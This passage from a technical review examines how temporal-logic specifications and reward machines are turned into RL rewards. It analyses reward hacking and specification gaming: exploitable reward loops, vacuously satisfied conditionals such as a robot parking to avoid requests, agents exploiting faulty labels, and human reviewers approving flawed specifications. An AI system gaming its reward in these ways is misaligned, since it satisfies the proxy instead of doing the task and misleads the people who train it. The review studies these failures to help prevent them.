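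Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when a learning algorithm can meet a stronger standard, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). In every environment, and for any chosen ε and δ, the algorithm must have at least a 1 − δ chance of producing a policy whose probability of satisfying the objective is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

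They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run satisfies it. For example, "the light is on now and at the next step" is learnable because it can be checked in two steps, but "eventually goal" isn't, because a run that hasn't reached the goal after a million steps might still reach it later.

Their explanation uses an agent with two actions. On each try, one action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it has seen one of these rare moves, it can't tell the actions apart and can only guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

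N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. As the agent doesn't know p, no number fixed in advance is enough.

Alur and colleagues independently reached a weaker version of this result, and their discussion of "always" formulas shows how sensitive these objectives are to small errors. Suppose one action never fails and another fails on average once in 10,000 steps. Over an infinite run, repeating the first satisfies "always safe" with probability 1, while repeating the second satisfies it with probability 0. A simulator whose failure probabilities are off by only 0.0001 can swap the two actions and make the worst policy look like the best. Over 1,000 steps, though, the riskier action has about a 90% chance of never failing.

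That last figure suggests why these theorems are less damaging to simulated control than they sound. Most simulated tasks have a step limit, and a formula such as "reach the goal within 500 steps" can always be judged true or false after a fixed number of steps. Yang, Littman and Carbin list other ways to avoid the problem, such as knowing a lower limit on the environment's transition probabilities, which whoever wrote the simulator might well know.

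Discounted rewards do have PAC algorithms, which is a possible advantage for reward code, but the guarantee covers only the discounted return, which can rank policies A and B the wrong way round. Deep reinforcement learning also loses much of this guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that deep Q-networks, a standard method using neural networks, are not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy even with an ordinary reward.

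### Robustness scores

The rewards described so far indicate only whether a run succeeded, but signal temporal logic (STL) can also measure by how much. Its basic statements are inequalities over real-valued signals, such as "the gripper is less than 0.2 m from the goal", and its operators can carry time intervals. F[0,10] means "at some time in the next 10 seconds", and G[0,10] means "throughout the next 10 seconds".

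The robustness score of a run is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) uses these scores as rewards, with formulas written in a close relative of signal temporal logic (STL) that doesn't require time limits.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| signal < c | c minus the signal |
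| not φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ | the smallest score of φ at any time in the interval |
| eventually φ | the largest score of φ at any time in the interval |

Li and colleagues proposed this partly as a remedy for reward hacking, because rewards put together by hand often fail to capture what a complex task means. Their scores do follow from the formula automatically. Whether they help an agent learn is a different matter, as a simplified version of one of their tasks shows. A robot arm must get within 0.2 m of a goal at some time in the next 10 seconds and stay more than 0.1 m from an obstacle throughout:

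F[0,10](goal distance < 0.2) ∧ G[0,10](obstacle distance > 0.1)

| Run | Closest to goal | Goal score | Closest to obstacle | Obstacle score | Score of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | −0.8 | 0.05 m | −0.05 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 m | −0.8 | 0.40 m | +0.30 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 m | −0.7 | 0.01 m | −0.09 | −0.7 |

Run 2 keeps well clear of the obstacle but gets no credit for it, because the minimum depends only on the worst condition. For the same reason, Run 3 gets the best score of the three for moving 10 cm nearer to the goal, even though it almost touches the obstacle.

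Taking the minimum does have the advantage that a robot can't make up for a dragging hip with extra speed, whereas it could with the added-up reward in the DrEureka experiment.

Engineers often replace the minimum with a smooth approximation so that every condition affects the score. For scores ρ₁ and ρ₂, a common choice is −(1/k) log(e^(−kρ₁) + e^(−kρ₂)), which gets closer to the true minimum as k grows. With k = 5, runs 1 and 2 score −0.805 and −0.801, so the agent now gets some credit for avoiding the obstacle, but very little. A smaller k gives more credit but makes the score less faithful to the formula.

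Units also affect how much each condition counts. A speed 2 m/s over its limit counts for more than a distance 0.5 m over its limit, although nobody decided that speed was more important. Rescaling the conditions fixes this, but the scale factors are hand-chosen weights much like those in reward code.

Averaging scores over many runs causes another problem. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a score of 0.1, while another scores 1.0 in 30% of runs and −0.1 in the rest. The second policy's average is 0.23, so training that maximises the average favours it, although it violates the formula in 70% of runs. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, avoid maximising average robustness for this reason.

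They also object that the score depends on the whole run, while standard algorithms require a reward that depends on the current state. They instead translate the STL formula into an automaton with a clock and derive rewards from its accepting condition. A policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with certainty. This returns to the approach used for LTL and relies less on the margins.

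### Two theorems that ignore the notation

The results above concern the gap between a formula and the reward derived from it. Theorems about the gap between the reward and the intended task don't depend on how the reward was written.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They found that almost no pairs are unhackable if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same value.

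The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Small changes to a policy shift these counts slightly in many directions. If two reward functions weight the counts differently, some small shift will raise one total and lower the other. Restricting attention to policies that already score well on the written reward doesn't remove the problem.

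A reward derived from a formula is also a function R on the states of the product, so the theorem applies to it too. Choosing LTL over Python can make a proxy unhackable only if the formula ranks policies exactly as the intended task does.

If the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a cleaning robot's policies are the sets of rooms it might clean. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a written reward of 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, that reward is unsafe, because it is higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone. A designer would have to know the true values fairly well to tell these cases apart.

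The other theorem is more useful to somebody writing a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that says how promising each state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, these rewards cancel except for the starting state's −Φ(s₀), because after discounting, the γΦ(s′) from each step offsets the −Φ(s) from the next. Every policy starts from the same state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of shaping changes the best policy in some environments.

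For example, suppose the potential in DoorKey is 0 without the key, 0.2 with the key, 0.5 with the door open and 0 once the episode has ended. With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are as follows.

| Event | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Picks up the key | +0.198 |
| Holds the key for another step | −0.002 |
| Drops the key | −0.2 |
| Opens the door | +0.295 |
| Takes another step with the door open | −0.005 |
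| Reaches the goal | −0.5 (plus the built-in reward) |

The agent gets extra reward early and loses it at the end. Waiting with the key slightly reduces its reward, whereas Claude Haiku's code added 0.01 for every such step. A potential can reward waiting only if it is negative. With a potential of −1 for holding the key and 0 for not having it, each step of waiting would add 0.01, but picking up the key would subtract 0.99, and even waiting forever would only make up that loss. The bicycle can't gain reward by circling either, since a full circle ends where it began.

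GPT-4o's reward machine nearly follows this pattern. It takes back 0.2 when the agent drops the key, but never takes back the 0.5 for the key and the door, so an agent keeps that reward even if it never reaches the goal. This probably does no harm in DoorKey, because the agent has to go through the door to reach the goal.

If an episode reaches its step limit while the agent holds the key, the potential must still drop to 0, or the agent keeps a small shaping reward for not finishing. More importantly, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the *original* reward, even if that reward contains mistakes. If the original success test accepts an upside-down brick, potential-based shaping will help the agent learn to flip the brick.

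The theorem applies to both forms. A programmer can write a potential in Python, and Toro Icarte and colleagues describe how to derive shaping rewards automatically from a reward machine. An auditor who sees γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in code can check the ending condition and then move on to the success test.

### Satisfying a formula without doing the task

Formulas can also go wrong with no translation error at all. Take a robot that should fetch a tool whenever somebody asks for one:

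G(asked → F delivered)

The arrow means "if … then". A run in which nobody ever asks satisfies this formula, because the "if" part never comes true and the "then" part is never tested. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It is harmless when the robot's behaviour doesn't affect whether people ask. But if people ask only when the robot is nearby, a policy that keeps the robot in a store cupboard satisfies the formula with probability 1, which is probably higher than a policy that tries to fulfil requests could achieve.

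Robustness scores can increase an agent's incentive to satisfy a conditional rule by keeping its condition false. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the score of "if φ then ψ" is either the score of ψ or the negated score of φ, whichever is larger. Suppose a robot must keep its speed below 0.2 m/s whenever a person is within 1 m. If the person is half a metre away, the best possible score is 0.2, for standing still. If the person is 3 m away, the score is 2 at any speed. An agent trained on this reward therefore earns ten times as much for staying 3 m away from people as for standing still half a metre from them. That might be acceptable for a floor-cleaning robot, but a robot that hands tools to people has to approach them.

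A related problem appears in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers that satisfy a formula however their environment behaves. Few controllers can cope with every possible environment, so engineers write specifications of the form "if the environment behaves like this, then the system must do that". For a delivery robot, the specification might be

(G F corridor clear) → (G F delivery)

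so that the robot has to keep delivering only if the corridor keeps clearing. A robot that parks in the corridor makes the "if" part false, and it has then satisfied the specification without delivering anything.

Synthesis tools often produce controllers that actively prevent an assumption about the environment from holding. *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) addresses this problem for GR(1), a widely used class of specifications with such assumptions. Its algorithm requires the controller to always leave the environment able to meet them.

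Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive in probabilistic form. If a policy that actually makes deliveries satisfies the specification in 95% of runs and staying parked satisfies it in 100%, staying parked is optimal. Replacing "if … then" with "and" removes this loophole, but then the robot fails whenever someone blocks the corridor, and it may learn extreme ways of keeping people out. Reward code can have the same loopholes, for example if it deducts points only for requests that the robot received and didn't fulfil. Automated tools can detect some vacuous formulas, and this is easier when the "if" is an explicit symbol with a fixed meaning.

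### What a guarantee covers

The strongest of these theorems show that a designer can turn a formula into a reward whose best policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. They assume that the environment is finite and fully observable, and that the training algorithm maximises the right kind of total reward.

All of these results take the labels as given. Yang, Littman and Carbin describe the labelling function as a classifier that assigns truth values to the propositions in each state, and their definitions treat its output as correct. So "satisfies the formula with probability 1" means that the sequence of *labels* satisfies the formula in every run. GPT-4o's function for "door open" returns true for any open door, so in a world with a second door that was already open, an agent could pick up the key and walk through that door to the goal without unlocking anything. It would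 satisfy the DoorKey formula every time, which is consistent with all the theorems.

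## Experiments with temporal logic and reward machines

Researchers who train agents with temporal logic or reward machines usually want faster learning or higher success rates, so they measure those. The five studies described below do the same, and none of them counted cases of reward hacking. Most of their evidence about hacking comes from the formulas and reward machines they print, the odd behaviour they describe, and the cases where the labels used to compute the agent's reward differed from the true ones.

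### A formula for placing toast

Li and colleagues, who proposed robustness scores as rewards, began with an example of reward hacking. An office-cleaning robot rewarded for every mess it cleans up may learn to make messes first. A formula such as "eventually the office is clean" removes this incentive, because the robot gains nothing by satisfying it twice. The researchers didn't test this example, but they compared formulas with hand-written rewards for robot arms.

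In the simpler of two simulated tasks, an arm with three joints had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. They trained it on three rewards:

- the robustness score of a formula that requires the arm to reach the goal, stay there and never touch an obstacle
- a step reward of 5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere
- a distance reward, −c₁ × (distance to the goal) + c₂ × (total distance to the obstacles)

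The distance reward depends heavily on its weights. If the goal and both obstacles are in the same direction, backing away by 1 m changes the reward by −c₁ + 2c₂, so the best policy is to move away whenever c₂ is more than half of c₁. Li and colleagues searched for good weights and reported the best result, in which the distance reward did about as well as the formula. In the harder task, where the arm had to visit three goals in order, the formula did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the step reward. Each result came from four training runs.

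"Better" here meant a higher robustness score on the formula. Li and colleagues used this measure because the three rewards have different scales and because a positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. But one of the three agents had trained on this same score, and an agent that exploited a flaw in the formula would have received a top score.

They then trained a real Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep its gripper closed until then, and to keep it open afterwards. The second rule prevents the robot from satisfying the last one by never reaching the slot. The policy trained on the formula succeeded in all ten trials. The policy trained on a hand-written distance reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper.

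The formula has no term for the bread because Li and colleagues chose not to track its position, so a robot with an empty gripper could satisfy every rule. Similarly, Eureka's robot hands could pass the kettle test without pouring any water. The formula also needed some manual tuning because the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100 and would otherwise have far outweighed distances in metres.

It is unclear whether the failed policy was reward hacking. It may have earned a high distance reward while mistiming the gripper, or it may have learned very little. Li and colleagues plotted only its robustness score, which would be low in either case.

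### Learned measures of progress

A robustness score requires a numerical measure of how close the robot is to meeting each condition. This is easy for "within 0.2 m of the goal" but not for "the drawer is open" in an image. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) learns such measures from recorded runs with correct labels. One neural network detects which propositions are true, and another estimates how close the agent is to making each one true or false. To estimate progress towards "A and B", the system takes the smaller of the estimates for A and B, and for "A or B" it takes the larger, as in a robustness score. It uses the results as potentials for shaping rewards, which it adds to the rewards from a hand-written reward machine.

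The table shows average true returns from five training runs. GeoGrid is an 8×8 grid with coloured shapes, and DrawerWorld has a simulated gripper, two drawers and three boxes.

| Task | No shaping | Shaping from machine state only | Shaping from learned progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: visit three triangles in order | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: visit three colours, avoid triangles | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
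| DrawerWorld: hold up the red box | 0 | 0 | 1,538 |
| DrawerWorld: find and lift the green box | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

In DrawerWorld, the agent almost never opened a drawer or lifted a box by chance, so it needed a signal about its progress between the reward machine's transitions.

These measures are only approximate. Taking the smaller of two estimates always overstates progress towards "A and B", most obviously when A and B can't both be true. Parac and Ardon (2026) used the same rule in *RM-VLM* and found that it occasionally gave agents misleading rewards. Li and colleagues also left the discount factor out of their shaping formula because this worked better in practice. An agent can then move to a promising state and wait there without a penalty, and the theorem that shaping preserves the best policy no longer applies.

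### GPT-4o as author and critic

People wrote the specifications in both of those studies. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-4o write them, using the following loop:

1. A generator model writes a reward machine from a description and an image of the task.
2. A critic model checks it against a list of common faults, including missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops and rewards large enough to "allow for reward hacking".
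3. The generator revises the machine, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. Another generator and critic do the same for the Python labelling functions.

A person can replace the critic in any round. Nobody had to correct the machines for DoorKey, a puzzle with a blocked door, or Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft. People dealt with two problems besides the missing dropped-key transition in UnlockPickup. GPT-4o's machine for KeyCorridor gave too few intermediate rewards, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors and entering new rooms. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, agents grasped the object but didn't move it to its target, so a person rescaled the rewards and left the events unchanged.

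Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents with three random seeds per experiment.

| Environment | Agents compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, three hard puzzles | Deep Q-network with the machine, without it, and with a curiosity bonus; a language model acting directly | Only the agent with the machine made progress, and its reward was nearly perfect |
| Craftium, mining a diamond | Agent with and without the machine | With the machine, the agent consistently collected wood, stone, iron and then the diamond; without it, the agent barely progressed |
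| Meta-World | Agent with the machine and agent with only a reward for success | The machine gave higher success rates in most tasks |

These gains are large, but none of the baselines had hand-written or generated shaping rewards for the individual steps. The experiments therefore show that GPT-4o's intermediate rewards help, but they don't test whether a state machine delivers such rewards better than a Python function would.

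Creus Castanyer and colleagues plotted the reward machine's reward and the task success rate together for one MiniGrid puzzle, UnlockToUnlock. The machine's reward rose first, and the success rate rose sharply once the agent could reliably complete the machine. If the agent had been hacking the machine, only the machine's reward would have risen. The headline results are success rates and returns, which did not require a comparable check.

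### A loop in the Meta-World machine

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also sketch a proof that a reward machine preserves the best policy for the original task under two conditions. The machine must have no cycle with a positive total reward, and the final reward must be larger than everything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the no-cycle condition, but the one they print for Meta-World doesn't. Three of its transitions form a loop:

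| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | gripper is near the object | u1 | +0.20 |
| u1 | gripper has grasped the object | u2 | +0.40 |
| u2 | gripper no longer has the object | u0 | −0.40 |

If the agent lets go of the object, it loses the reward for grasping but keeps the 0.20 for getting near. The reward machine returns to its starting state while the gripper is still next to the object, so the agent can immediately earn the 0.20 again.

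A successful run earns 2.9 from the reward machine, plus the environment's own reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Creus Castanyer and colleagues used, a grasp-and-release loop every 20 steps would be worth about 0.20 / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 1.1, so finishing would still yield more. A loop every 5 steps would be worth about 4.1, so looping could yield more than finishing. The researchers don't report any agent doing this.

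The loop could also give reward by accident. If the grasp detector flickered, the machine could record a release and a new grasp even though the gripper had held the object the whole time, and the agent would get another 0.20.

This is a repeatable reward, the same fault as in Claude Haiku's DoorKey code. It is easier to find here because a reader only has to add three numbers, but the notation doesn't make it obvious without that check. Changing −0.40 to −0.60 would fix the fault, which is still in the published machine.

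The printed Craftium machine has a different error. Collecting stone moves it from u1 to u2, but the reward for stone is listed under a move from u0 to u1. Iron and the diamond have the same mismatch, so the machine as printed gives a reward of 0.25 for wood and nothing afterwards. The agents learned the full sequence, so this is probably a misprint.

### From text to a state machine

A language model can write a good reward machine but connect it to faulty labels. Creus Castanyer and colleagues asked open models of various sizes to write machines and labelling code for 1,000 small grid tasks. Larger models generally did better, but Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labelling code. Someone who reviewed only its machines would have approved specifications that didn't work. Another language model judged the results, so the scores are weak evidence of exactly how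 often each kind of error occurred.

Parac and Ardon used a stricter test. They had Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, write ten reward machines for each of 12 tasks. For each machine, they listed the shortest sequences of labels, up to 15 steps long, that complete the task. They counted the machine as equivalent to one written by an expert if the two machines' lists were identical.

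| Propositions | Instructions to the model | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | One small machine for each independent sub-goal | 120 of 120 |
| Written by an expert | One machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |
| Written by the model | One small machine for each independent sub-goal | 114 of 120 |

Most of the failures with a single machine came from three robot tasks in which the sub-goals can be completed in any order. The model failed all 30 attempts at these tasks. When it wrote separate machines, ordinary software combined them and handled the orderings.

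The six failures in the last row were malformed machines, such as ones where two transitions applied at once. Software can usually reject these before training. A valid machine for the wrong task would be more dangerous, but this test found none in that setting.

The model had considerable help from people, who had written out the physical rules of each environment, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. The test also treats the expert's reward machine as correct, so it can't reveal a requirement that both the expert and the model left out.

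Parac and Ardon trained policies only with the expert-written machines and propositions. They tested translation and learning separately, so nobody knows how often the full process, from a sentence to a trained agent, would have succeeded.

### Labels from images

In the training experiments, Gemma 4 also did the labelling, by answering yes-or-no questions about images from recorded runs. This worked almost perfectly in GeoGrid and in a simple 3D room, but not in a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube.

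| Proposition | Frames in which it was true | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

The window labels were less accurate than answering "not open" every time, which would have been right in 63.9% of frames. Inspecting the reward machine would not reveal this.

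Parac and Ardon trained agents on these labels with two methods. One treated every label as correct, and the other tracked the uncertainty about the machine's state. For comparison, they also trained some agents on true labels and others to imitate the recorded behaviour. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Imitation | Labels trusted | Uncertainty tracked | True labels |
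|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second task, Close+Lock, used the expert's formal specification throughout. Bad labels alone reduced success from 0.97 to 0.53 or less.

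Tracking uncertainty may not account for the whole rise from 0.16 to 0.53, because the agents that trusted the labels also used a simpler reward machine, without extra states such as "unlocked". With the same uncertain labels, a different training algorithm reached 0.92 on Close+Lock but did worse than the original algorithm on both cube tasks. So how much a given set of label errors hurts performance also depends on the training algorithm.

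The success rates that Parac and Ardon report also don't show what the unsuccessful agents were doing. An agent that left the window open in a position that Gemma 4 labelled "closed" would be hacking its reward, while an agent that got contradictory rewards might just be confused. Parac and Ardon also report the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by how well it did in test episodes. If a policy learned the task and later drifted into exploiting bad labels, they would have reported its earlier success.

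### Tracking uncertainty

An agent that treats its labels as correct assumes that the machine is in one definite state. An agent can instead keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, and update it after every image. For each situation the agent might be in, the update takes into account how likely that situation was beforehand and how likely it was to produce the observed labels.

In an example from Parac and Ardon, an agent in GeoGrid must reach a red object. Every object has a colour and a shape. The agent hasn't reached a red object yet, and Gemma 4 now labels the agent's square "red" but reports no shape. Suppose the model detects 90% of the properties that are present and has a 5% chance of falsely reporting each one that is absent.

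| Real situation | Chance beforehand | Chance of the label "red" alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Red circle or red triangle | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.077 | 0.002 |

The other four objects add almost nothing. The probability that the agent has reached a red object is 0.002 / (0.037 + 0.002), or about 0.06 with unrounded figures. If reaching red is worth 1, the agent receives 0.06, whereas trusting the label would have given it the full reward for standing on an empty square. If the labels had been "red" and "circle", which are consistent with each other, the probability would have been 0.84.

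Parac and Ardon randomly flipped some correct GeoGrid labels to measure the benefit. The agent's task was to visit all six objects in a fixed order of colours.

| Labels flipped | Episodes in which trusting them gave a wrong machine state | Success, labels trusted | Success, uncertainty tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

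The labelling function was right 98% of the time, but it corrupted almost half of these episodes because each one depended on many labels being right. If an episode had 30 such labels, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, which is close to the share corrupted here.

Tracking requires a good estimate of the error rates, which requires some true labels. When the real error rate was 5% and Parac and Ardon set the assumed rate to 10%, success fell from 0.52 to zero.

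Both the method and this test also assume that errors are independent from one image to the next, which is a more basic problem for anyone worried about hacking. A vision model that mistakes an empty square for a red one will probably make the same mistake when it sees that square again. In the example above, each repetition of the false label multiplies the probability that the agent has *not* arrived by about 0.94, so an agent that stood still for 11 such images would collect about half of the reward.

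### Errors that repeat

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies this problem. Its simplest example is a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly in a cell that it considers 30% likely to contain gold. If it treats each dig as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.51 after two digs (1 − 0.7²) and to 0.97 after ten. The probability actually stays at 0.30, because every dig is in the same cell, which either contains gold or doesn't.

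One study compared three ways of tracking a reward machine's state: trusting the most likely label, treating labelling errors as independent, and training a network to predict the state from everything the agent has seen. The first two led to some strange behaviour.

| Environment | Tracking method | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Trusts the likeliest label | Digs up pyrite from a nearby cell that it rates 60% likely to be gold, then goes straight to the depot |
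| Gold mining | Treats errors as independent | Digs in the same place again and again |
| Traffic light | Trusts the likeliest label | Reverses through the crossing, even on red, because its only camera faces forwards |
| Kitchen | Treats errors as independent | Wanders around outside the kitchen and leaves the chores undone |

In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done, and the agent can check only by entering the kitchen. The faulty tracker treats every step the agent spends outside as a new one-in-three chance that the chore is done. After ten steps, it gives each chore a 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98% probability of being done.

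These agents failed because label errors gave them a false record of their own progress. Their behaviour looks like reward hacking but isn't, because Li and colleagues based the rewards on the true labels during training. The robot received no reward for delivering pyrite, and the car was penalised for running the red light. The label errors affected only the machine state that each policy received as an input.

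In a fourth environment, agents trained on the true reward even learned to avoid label errors. A robot car had to touch a pillar of the right colour, and the labels were least reliable at the edge of the area that counted as touching. The agents learned to drive closer to the pillar, where the labels were reliable.

Li and colleagues didn't test a version in which the tracked state also determined the reward. In that version, training would have had the opposite effect. Digging carried no penalty in the gold-mining task, so ten digs in one uncertain cell would have raised the expected reward for a delivery from 0.30 to 0.97.

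The third method, which predicts the machine's state from the whole history, performed about as well as an agent with true labels. However, its network had to learn from thousands of episodes with the correct machine states attached, and each new reward machine needs a new network.

### Agents paid by learned labels

Reward hacking through labeling errors is most likely when the labels are poor, the agent's reward depends on them, and the agent can explore freely until it finds an error that increases its reward. None of the experiments combined all three conditions.

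| Experiment | Labels | Reward computed from | Free to explore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, mining, traffic and kitchen | Unreliable | True labels | Yes |
| Parac and Ardon, robot scene | Unreliable | Reported labels | No, trained on recorded runs |
| Parac and Ardon, GeoGrid with new interaction | Nearly perfect | Reported labels | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* | Learned from clean simulator data | Learned labels | Yes |

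Of these, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* comes closest. Its agents never saw a true reward while training on a task. A reward machine rewarded them based on the output of a learned labelling network, and Li and colleagues then scored them with the true labels. The high true scores in GeoGrid mean that little hacking could have occurred there. The 0.61 for finding and lifting the green box is harder to interpret, because either label errors or incomplete learning could explain it. The labelling task was also easy, since the network received exact object positions in DrawerWorld and a clean encoding of each square in GeoGrid rather than camera images.

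Agents trained with one of the baselines in this study did hack their reward. The baseline replaced the reward machine with a single network, trained on the same recorded runs to predict the reward for each complete task. In DrawerWorld, agents trained on its predictions earned a high predicted return but almost no return under the true labels.

The recorded runs help explain the difference. One task was to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order, but no run involved deliberate handling of more than one box. The baseline network therefore had no examples of the completed task and had to extrapolate what success looked like. The labelling network only had to recognise each box being lifted, and it had examples of all three. The reward machine then combined its labels by fixed rules.

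This is the best experimental evidence in these studies that a formal specification can prevent reward hacking, but the experiment compared the specification with an opaque learned reward, not with reward code. A short Python function that checked the same three labels in the same order would have had the same advantage. A formal language fixes how propositions combine, but the propositions themselves can still be ambiguous. Li and colleagues list this weakness under reward hacking, and the Python function would have shared it.

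## Studies of people checking specifications and rewards

People may not check a specification or reward correctly, or at all, even when it is easy to check in principle. Creus Castanver and colleagues published a Meta-World machine with a loop that gives 0.20 each time round, a fault that anyone could find by adding up three numbers. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. None reported asking anyone other than its authors to interpret one.

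### Approving a capture-the-flag plan

Siu and colleagues ran such a test themselves with 62 adults, mostly from the general public but including some formal-methods researchers. Each person judged 30 cases from a grid-based game of capture the flag. A case consisted of a map and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

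- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
- invalid, because some plans satisfy it and lose

This is close to an auditor's job, since a plan that satisfies the specification and loses the game is specification gaming.

Suppose a specification requires blue to be at the flag at least once and at home at least once in the next 20 steps. A person might picture blue fetching the flag and returning, see that this plan satisfies both conditions, and approve the specification. But if blue starts at home, it satisfies the second condition immediately, so it can go to the flag and stay there for the rest of the game. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants made this kind of mistake because they stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

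The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, and always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The three-way scoring slightly understates how well people did, since someone who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got no credit. People were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is a dangerous kind of error. Both effects were large.

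Participants saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation and a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although all of them were fairly short.

People with more experience in formal methods tended to score a little higher (the rank correlation was 0.28). The 13 people who knew the subject well were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. A designer who asks an expert to check a specification therefore can't use the expert's confidence to judge whether the answer is right.

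### Drawing a counterexample

In *STL*, a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to show their work. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which one agent had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one square of a red player. They answered either valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

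A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other participants first had to draw paths on the map. To answer "valid", they needed three winning paths that satisfied the specification, and to answer "invalid", they needed one losing path that also satisfied it. For some of these participants, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
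|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, software checks them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. With about 15 people per group after exclusions, the study was probably too small to detect a gain of less than about 15 points, so a modest benefit is still possible. The overall average of 65% isn't evidence of an improvement on the earlier 45%, because the game, the wording and the number of possible answers had all changed.

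The paths people drew are more informative than their scores. A losing path allowed by the specification proves that the specification is invalid, but three winning paths show very little, since a bad specification can allow thousands of winning paths and one losing path. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. When the specification was invalid, people who correctly rejected it were less likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it than people who wrongly approved it. Some of them had evidently rejected it because of a losing path that it already ruled out. A designer who acted on their reasoning would try to fix a fault that didn't exist and leave the real one in place.

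Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve may depend on the task. One participant had a good method for resisting this tendency. They imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and asked whether the specification would prevent that. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by showing people runs that barely satisfy a formula.

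### Misread formulas

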